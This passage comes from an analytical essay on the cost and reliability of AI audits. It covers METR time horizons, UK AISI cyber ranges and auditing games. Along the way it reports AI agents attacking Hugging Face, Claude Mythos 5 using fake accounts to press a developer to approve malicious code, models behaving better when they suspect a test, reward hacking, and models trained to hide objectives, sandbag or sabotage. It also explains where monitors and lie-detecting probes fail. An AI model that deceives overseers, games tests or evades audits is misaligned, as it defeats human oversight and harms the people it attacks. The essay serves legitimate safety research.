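The last row is plausible. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a study that simulated working with models capable of 200-hour tasks. Kinniment and colleagues find that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the cost of baselines will grow tenfold in a year for a tester who always matches the tasks to the best model.

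Testers can avoid some or all of this cost. Having one person attempt each 27-hour task would cost $405,000 instead of $1.2 million, but testers wouldn't learn how much skilled people differ. They can also estimate how long a task would take without having anyone do it, as Kwa and colleagues did for 21 of their 169 tasks. But an error in those estimates causes an error in the time horizon. If the tasks take people twice as long as the testers believe, the model's true horizon is about twice the published one.

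Many audits don't need a human baseline, such as a test of whether a model can break into a certain kind of network. How long a person would take matters for forecasting the model's effect on the economy or on AI research, but much less for checking whether a safeguard works.

### The price of an investigation

To learn why a model misbehaved, investigators have to read what it did, and with enough agents there is more to read than people can manage. In the summer of 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. AI agents did most of the reading, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that the investigation used roughly $400,000 in API credits. That is about $300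 per transcript, although the money also paid for work on the messages and for experiments.

The investigators' time cost far less than the computing. Three people working on site eight hours a day for six days, at $150 an hour, would cost $21,600, not counting the time they spent writing up. The computing cost about 18 times as much. Cheaper tokens would therefore make an investigation like this much less expensive, but they would barely reduce the cost of human baselines, which goes almost entirely to paying people.

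OpenAI provided the credits free. METR does not accept payment from developers for such assessments, but its policy allows it to take credits.

Spread over six days, $400,000 is about $67,000 a day. At that rate, a two-month investigation would cost about $4 million. METR estimates over $10 million, so it must have in mind more intensive work, with daily spending at least two and a half times as high. The gap may be larger, because the six days were split across three visits between 29 July and 16 August. If the investigators also used credits between visits, they spent less than $67,000 a day on average.

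The $10 million is an estimate for work that nobody has yet done, by an organisation that would like to see it done, so it deserves some caution. But OpenAI's own inquiry suggests it is not extravagant. The company used 3 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one hour's work by a single specialised chip). At $2 an hour, the rental price that the Chinese company DeepSeek assumed in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that would be worth $6 million, before paying any staff.

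### How much cheaper testing can get

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Epoch AI, 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark. This helps auditors who use AI to read transcripts, because last year's best model for the job soon becomes cheap. But auditors have to pay full price to test the newest model, and its longer tasks use more tokens. Greater efficiency offsets some of this. Irregular found that successful runs with GPT-6 Astra cost substantially less than with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token.

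Testers can also ask fewer questions. The usual method comes from school examinations and is called item response theory. It assigns a model an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a number a that describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

and the information that the answer provides about θ is a² × P × (1 − P). This is largest when P is one half. A question that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly gives 0.25a², while one that it has a 95% chance of answering correctly gives only about 0.05a². The well-matched question is worth about five of the easy ones.

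In *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues used this theory to pick 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A model's answers to those 100 predicted its score on the whole test with an average error of about two percentage points, for less than 1% of the cost. Plain random sampling does nearly as well. For a model that scores 80%, 100 questions drawn at random give an average error of about three points.

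In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods for estimating a model's benchmark score from a subset of the questions. Across 19 benchmarks, most did not consistently beat a simple average over a random sample. The methods use earlier models' results to learn which questions are informative, and they did worst when the new model was better than all the earlier ones, which is the case that matters for an auditor of frontier models.

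Adaptive testing chooses each question based on the answers so far. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) report in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* that it gave more valid and less variable results on MMLU with a fiftieth of the questions. It could save more on long tasks, because a tester who sees a model fail every eight-hour task has little reason to pay for the 27-hour ones.

These ways of cutting costs don't help much with rare failures. A small set of questions can estimate an average score because a model's performance on one question helps predict its performance on others, but it will almost certainly miss dangerous help that the model gives once in 10,000 requests. The savings are therefore largest for measurements of general ability, which were already among the cheaper parts of an audit.

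AI can also do the marking. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), people took 86.5 hours to assess how well coding agents had completed 55 tasks, which would have cost about $1,300 at $15 an hour. An AI judge that could inspect the agents' files did the same job in two hours for about $31, and its verdicts matched the human majority's about 90% of the time. OpenAI's automated judge for PaperBench cost about $66 a paper and scored 0.83 against expert marking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

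An error rate of 10% is tolerable in a leaderboard but a serious problem in a search for rare events. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 breaks the rules, and an AI judge is right 90% of the time about both good and bad answers. Among 10,000 answers, it would correctly flag 9 of the 10 violations and wrongly flag 999 harmless answers. An auditor would have to read about a thousand answers to find those nine, which is still about a tenth of the work of reading all 10,000. The judge is useful as a filter if a person checks what it flags and someone accounts for what it misses.

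Investigations run into the same difficulty. Wijk and colleagues describe the agents that did most of their analysis as "often-unreliable", and they had to merge two categories of message because their classifier could not tell them apart. In *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports the researchers' warning that relying on AI in this way could weaken the investigation. But without AI, three people could not have got through the material in six days.

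As early as 2022, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al.) used language models to generate 154 sets of questions about behaviour such as flattery, and human workers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. A 27-hour hacking task is harder for a person to check than a short question, and errors can get through, such as the impossible tasks in ExploitGym.

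Some costs fall because evaluators share their tools. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations at very large scale, so a new auditor does not have to build one from scratch. At least one government unit now uses it.

### Prohibitive for whom?

A two-month investigation costing $10 million would be a major expense for a nonprofit such as METR. It would have used more than half of the roughly $17 million that METR announced in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund.

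These costs are small relative to the largest developers' revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). If each company paid for six such $10 million investigations a year, the total of $120 million would be 0.12% of that revenue. Both companies have enormous computing bills, but a cost of that size seems unlikely to be prohibitive for them. Free credits cost a developer less than their list price, which includes its profit margin.

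Training costs are perhaps a fairer comparison, since an audit is part of the work of producing a model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. A $10 million investigation would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run.

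Some capable models cost much less. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The run took 2.8 million GPU hours, slightly fewer than OpenAI used to investigate one incident. If a rule required a $10 million investigation of every model, a developer like DeepSeek would pay nearly twice as much for the investigation as for the training run. Cost is therefore a serious objection to a uniform requirement for small developers, but a much weaker one to a requirement that grows with a developer's revenue, or that reserves the most expensive work for the most capable models and for serious incidents.

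If only developers can afford audits, auditors may come to depend on them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs $400,000 in free credits from a company to examine it would have difficulty meeting the second condition, even if it takes no fee.

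Money would not immediately fix the shortage of people. Even if a developer paid for METR's credits, someone would still have to design the next test. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that describes METR and other independent organisations as "woefully under-resourced", struggling to build benchmarks fast enough and to run all the assessments that companies and governments request.

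## Whether tests still measure the newest models

People who can build tests are scarce, and their tests become less useful as models improve. Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, leaving little room for a better model to score higher. If tests always saturated before auditors could use them, more money and staff would not make audits work. METR's time horizons and the British government's cyber ranges are good cases for checking whether this happens, because in each case one organisation has tested successive models in much the same way.

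### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began by timing people. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Models then attempt the same tasks, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

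ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The left side of the equation is then zero, so t = 2^(α/β).

With invented values of α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, and t in minutes, the 50% horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. The model would succeed on 77% of 16-minute tasks and on 14% of tasks that take people eight and a half hours. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 13 minutes. Kwa and colleagues likewise found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, so a model with a one-hour horizon does not reliably complete tasks that take people an hour. METR's calculation of the horizon ignores how long the model itself takes.

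To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Suppose the hardest part of a suite is twenty tasks of eight hours each. With the same β, a model with a 30-hour horizon would solve about 15 of them, and a model with a 60-hour horizon about 17. Doubling the horizon would add only about two solved tasks, and luck can easily change the count by that much.

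By early 2026, METR's test tasks were becoming too easy to measure the newest models precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR's time horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had enlarged its suite only in January, but its *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter already described the larger version as nearly saturated. Claude Mythos, a stronger Anthropic model, was difficult to measure for the same reason. METR's chart stopped with that model in May 2026, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

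METR's human completion times are least reliable for the long tasks, where it needs them most. It had no valid human time for 29% of the suite's 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, and Cotra notes that this was more common for the long tasks. Running the model more often helps only partly. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs on a single task would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so a tester learns less from repeating a task than from adding a new one.

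### The November 2026 update

METR's next update, in November, used new, harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues based their 27-hour figure on the tasks whose answers a program can check. Their doubling time of 3.6 months is about half the seven months that METR reported in March 2025, when the best horizon was about 50 minutes. So METR could again measure the leading models after its old suite had nearly saturated. But the update came six months after the last point on the old chart, and at the new rate horizons would have more than tripled in that time.

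Readings near a test's ceiling can mislead even specialists. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon of any model would be 24 hours by the end of the year. The reading for Opus 4.6 soon made that guess seem much too low, but METR's November figure, from a different set of tasks, is close to 24 hours.

The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. An auditor can rely on METR's evidence that models are improving quickly, but a rule that took effect at a particular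 number of hours would need a wide margin.

Nguyen and Fithian add that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. On the old tasks, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and the relationship between length and difficulty beyond 30 hours may not resemble the one below it.

Horizons on test tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in internal use. Part of the gap may depend on whose time is used to measure a task's length. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the software's maintainers, so a task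 that takes a newcomer a day might take a maintainer an hour or two.

### The British cyber ranges

The UK AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can take over a simulated network, so their results do not depend on human timings. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version did better. By December, two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run.

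| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
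| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

When models are run only a few times, differences in their results can be due to chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, results at least as far apart as 3 and 6 out of 10 would still occur more than a third of the time.

The conditions also favoured the models. On The Last Ones, they started with access to the network and instructions to attack it, and faced no active defenders or penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy was a harder target. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, followed many standard defensive practices and did not deliberately build in a way for attackers to enter. But according to AISI, the models' cyber safeguards were off, there were again no active defenders, and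 a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

Success on a cyber range is strong evidence of ability, because untried prompts can't change the fact that the model broke into the network. Twelve successes in twelve runs also rule out, with 95% confidence, a true success rate below about 78% on that range. They do not show that the model could break into a company's network while staff were watching it, or that a member of the public could get the same help with the safeguards on.

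Failing a test is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than passing one. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, but in April Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. On The Last Ones, models were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and a higher limit would probably have raised their scores. An auditor who reports a failure therefore also needs to report the token limit, the tools and the date.

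A saturated test shows only the minimum a model can do. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every attempt at Zero Energy, so their success rates cannot show which is better. Their speeds still differ, with a median successful run of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Last Ones gave more information before any model finished it, because the testers counted the steps each model completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

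Harder tests did exist for GPT-6 Astra. It solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top grade, "Elite". But the grades did not match what was difficult for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved a slightly smaller share of the "Easy" challenges (14%) than of the "Hard" ones.

AISI's estimates of the trend have become outdated as quickly as its tests. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since outpaced that too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute regards much of this ability as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming.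 If so, a model may be able to hack even if its developer never trained it to, and an auditor still needs to run the cyber tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests of how a model behaves, as opposed to what it can do, have a further problem called evaluation awareness, in which the model recognizes that it is probably being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

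That figure measures how often the possibility of a test came up, not whether it changed the model's behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 0.5% when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, testers will see misbehaviour in about 0.7% of them. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, the rate there will be 5%, about seven times as high. But if suspicion doesn't affect behaviour, the test result is accurate however often the model suspects a test.

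Anthropic has published some evidence on how test awareness affects models' behavior. Its investigators examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2, and an AI judge linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no indication of which way those choices went or how much they changed. METR says more definitely that models can choose to behave better under test and do so.

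If test awareness had only a small average effect, that would reassure an auditor estimating ordinary behaviour more than one looking for rare failures, because a model could reverse its answer to one question in a hundred and barely change the average.

Even specialists with good access can disagree about why a newer model behaves better. During a cyber evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI investigated, but the two organisations disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement.

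A model can also misjudge whether it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in such cases is weaker evidence, since the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test. AISI reports that visible reasoning, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, is also becoming a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

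### A trial that outlasted its models

Some of the strongest research designs are slow. In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues assigned 153 novices to groups at random, and the assessors did not know who had used AI. The trial ran from June to August 2025. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked on tasks that together model the production of a virus.

Laboratory work gave a very different result from tests on a computer. In the computer tests reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory, AI gave no significant advantage on the core tasks. But only nine people completed them, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

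The participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 came out during the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 was released four days before it ended. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate of the risk from frontier models.

The trial still shows how far written tests can overstate what novices achieve in the lab. An auditor could use it to interpret a newer model's test scores, but would have to assume that the gap between test scores and lab results has not closed, and checking that would take another trial.

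When METR measured how much AI speeds up programmers, some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to work without it. The results therefore probably understated the effect, and METR now considers the study design unreliable. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it.

### Renewing the tests

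Testers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, as METR and AISI have both done. Apart from the price, the main obstacle is timing. Zero Energy took five months to build. If abilities double every 3.6 months, they grow 2.6-fold in that time, so a test that was just hard enough when work began would be too easy by the time it was finished. To stay hard enough for another year after that, the test would need tasks about 26 times as long as the best current model can manage. That model can manage 27-hour tasks, so the new ones would have to take about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work.

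METR has begun adding tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in its original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI does not yet help much to design new tests. When METR asked models to devise some, its staff judged none of the evaluations they proposed useful.

But evaluators can give a warning without a harder test. AISI concluded that the results on Zero Energy support OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A regulator can act on that finding without knowing the full extent of the models' abilities.

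Saturation is a bigger problem when an auditor wants to clear a model by showing that its abilities fall below some threshold. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes this problem. Only a test that a model fails can support an upper limit on its abilities, so testers have to keep building harder tests. Once every leading model is over the threshold, auditors have less reason to look for an upper limit and more reason to check whether the safeguards hold. AISI's runs on Zero Energy could not check this because the safeguards were off.

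## Experiments in which auditors search for a known fault

When auditors find nothing wrong with a real model, they can't tell whether it has no serious fault or they missed one. Researchers get round this by planting a fault themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and other people, who don't know what the misbehaviour is, try to find it. The organisers know the answer, so they can measure how often auditors find it. If they include some models with no planted fault, they can also count false alarms.

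A single success in a fair auditing game shows that an auditor with some degree of access can sometimes uncover what a model hides, but not how often auditors succeed or what they need to do so.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known game is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Developers often train chat models against a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models have systematic biases that lead them to overrate some answers. Anthropic explains in a later account that Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit those biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that the team used documents describing the behaviour to plant it, then trained the model not to admit to it.

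Four teams of people then investigated the model, and three found the objective. Goyal and colleagues point to the difference in access, since the three successful teams had the model's weights and training data and the fourth could only query the model through an API.

Four teams is a very small sample. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so their results don't show how much each helped. When Anthropic later set AI agents the same challenge, it found that tools for reading the model's internals and a tool for searching the training data were both key to winning. An outside auditor who received the weights without the data might therefore do worse than the three successful teams.

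### Varying access, data and computing separately

Goyal and colleagues separate these resources by replacing the human auditors with small neural networks called probes. They vary each probe's access to the model, number of queries, and number of parameters. A probe with the least access gets only the model's output. With more access it gets the numerical score behind the output, and then the model's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. For every combination of access, data and computing, the researchers train probes on cases where they know the right answer and test them on new cases, repeating the process 64 times.

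The results are plotted as contour lines, each joining combinations of resources that give equally good audits. Where a line slopes, an auditor can trade one resource for another, for example by using more queries to make up for missing access. If the line runs parallel to a resource's axis, more of that resource doesn't improve the audit.

The scores are a lower limit on what auditors could achieve, because a better auditing technique might do more with the same resources. But the curves show the best of the 64 runs as judged on the test cases, which inflates the scores somewhat. On one of the language models, for instance, a small probe scored 0.806 in its best run and 0.777 on average.

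**Fairness.** The probe had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, rewarding some for unequal treatment and penalising others for it, and allowed 4 to 100 queries per estimate. If the probe was reasonably large, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

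This is to be expected, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor who can see outputs can measure it directly and mostly needs more of them. Access to the hidden layers is a poor substitute for more outputs. With 50 yes-or-no answers from each group, split about evenly, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.10. Halving that error takes four times as many answers.

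**Manipulated answers.** In this experiment, the developer sometimes cheats by reporting the model's response to a different input, one that resembles the auditor's query but gets the opposite answer with similar confidence. The probe has to tell these false reports from honest ones. Its score, called AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen false report as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

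Across 1,500 small classifiers, probes that saw only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. This is consistent with the theorems on manipulated audits, which also leave an auditor who can only ask questions in a weak position. Averaged over the other resources, seeing the numerical score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. With all of this access, the average was about 0.69. That is well short of reliable, but it includes probes trained on a single query per model. Performance improved up to about 100 queries per model and then levelled off.

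The value of access also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant of the experiment, Goyal and colleagues replaced the query with the nearest input that got the opposite answer, without matching the model's confidence. Those inputs were borderline, with scores close to zero, and a probe with access to the score detected almost all of them.

None of these auditors had the model's weights. An auditor with the weights could run the query and compare the result with the developer's report, without any probe, but would still have to confirm that the weights belong to the model in use.

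**Lies.** For the last task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models, from Mistral, Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen), with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asks whether a simple statement, such as "Bishkek is a city", is true. The model has instructions, which the probe can't see, either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model gets that statement right under neutral instructions. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probes.

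| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also the probabilities of the words in the reply | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did better than one with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. Nearly all the benefit came from that one layer, so a developer could have given the auditor most of what it needed by revealing very little.

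How far extra data could make up for less access varied a lot between models. On Mistral's model, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored 0.883, and 180 transcripts with one hidden layer scored 0.884, so about 17 times as much data made up for the missing layer. On Qwen, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored 0.884, while 100 with a hidden layer scored 0.983, and no amount of data in the study made up the difference. A rule on access based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

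Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. In some, a user states a harmful purpose and the model pretends not to know the answer to a dangerous question, or picks a wrong option. In others, the model falsely describes its own character. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on the new kinds. On the wrong-option lies, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing.

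More access did not always help with these unfamiliar lies. On the wrong-option lies, scores peaked when the probe used word probabilities and fell a little when it also used hidden layers. With full access, more data also lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies, from 0.70 with 300 transcripts to 0.67 with 3,000. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes fitted their training examples too closely, and may partly have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. Consistent with this, Llama's score fell least on the false self-descriptions, where the instructions can also tell the model to lie.

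This seems to be the most important result for auditing frontier models. A model that deceives its developer would presumably do so without being told to, and nobody can give auditors 3,000 labelled examples of a kind of lie that hasn't been caught yet. A lie detector's score on familiar lies is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect the lies auditors most want to catch.

Extra computing seldom helped with manipulation or lies, but "computing" in this finding means the size of the probe. Training all the lie-detection probes took 458 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $1,000 at $2 an hour. METR spent most of its credits at OpenAI on AI agents that read transcripts, and the study is not evidence that investigators could do such work on a small budget.

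### AI systems as auditors

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can run the game often enough to estimate the agent's success rate. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) did this with the Marks game. Its investigator agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When many investigators worked in parallel and another agent combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

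That gain is smaller than it may appear, because just four independent attempts would give a 43% chance of at least one success. Either the investigators tended to make the same mistakes, or the system often failed to pick out the right finding from the wrong ones. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so the rates may be higher than they would be on a new game.

Two other agents did better on narrower tasks. One builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

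Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of games. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, with documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and used two methods of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, examined each of them 16 times with each set of tools.

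With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. In that tool, a second AI model writes many pieces of raw text, and the model being audited continues them without the chat format. Tools for reading or altering the model's internals helped on some of the easier models, but on average they made results worse on models with the stronger training against confessing. One such tool, which pushes a model's internal activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, because models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent followed the false leads.

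This appears to contradict the Marks game, where the auditors limited to an API failed. The results differ partly because "black-box" can mean different kinds of access. The best tools in AuditBench let the auditor write the beginning of the model's reply, make the model write the user's next message, or drop the chat format. An ordinary chat interface allows none of these, though a developer could allow them all without revealing any weights. AuditBench is therefore not evidence that the access customers have is enough for an audit.

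The high score for raw text is also partly due to how the researchers planted the behaviours. The tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned a behaviour from documents, probably because continuing a document resembles what those models had trained on. A model that develops a fault by accident may not have trained on documents describing it. The hardest group of models had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

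The ranking of tools has already changed once. *AuditBench* appeared in February 2026, and in April *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reported a method that beat every black-box and white-box tool on the same models. The method adds a small trained component that makes a model describe the behaviours it has learned, so an auditor would need permission to modify the model or a developer willing to do it. Comparisons of black-box and white-box auditing therefore depend partly on which tools exist at the time.

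Detection was uneven in other experiments. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that black-box methods and an automated auditor missed a planted loyalty when the auditor did not know whom it favoured, and that knowing this raised detection only modestly. In tests for deliberate underperformance, black-box access was not enough to identify the altered models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), while AI auditors caught 71% to 81% of synthetic cases in a study covered by OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*.

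### False alarms

Sheshadri and colleagues count a run as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses is right. This standard is reasonable for comparing tools, but a successful run can include nine wrong guesses, and a real auditor would have to investigate them all.

OpenTools reports that AI auditors reading agents' logs caught about 98% of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by a shortcut the task's designers did not intend. The auditors also raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so about three in five of their warnings were wrong. As with AI judges that mark answers, a larger share of warnings would be wrong where misconduct is rarer. If reward hacking were a tenth as common, equally accurate auditors would raise at least 15 false alarms for every real catch.

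In the game most like a real audit, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two benign versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 conversations using the settings from Anthropic's real pre-release audits. Samuel Bowman, who reviews the results in those audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

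He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance that each was trying to sabotage the company at over 97% for the three saboteurs and under 50% for the two benign models. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, however, catching three saboteurs out of three is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and raising no false alarms on two benign models is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

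The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but averaging over thousands of conversations, many of which showed other kinds of erratic behaviour, hid the evidence. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. This suggests that auditors with limited time should have people read the worst conversations before anyone looks at an average.

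The saboteurs were not trying to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model which passed off sabotage as honest mistakes would be much harder to catch. The auditor also worked for the developer and used its internal tools. The game therefore supports the claim that a company can detect blatant sabotage in a model near the frontier of its time. It did not test whether an outside body could do so with less access.

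### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, for two reasons. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief extra training alters a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, whereas a fault that develops over all of training may be more diffuse. In most games the auditors also know that a fault exists and can keep looking until they find it, but an auditor of a real model has to decide when to stop without knowing whether there is one.

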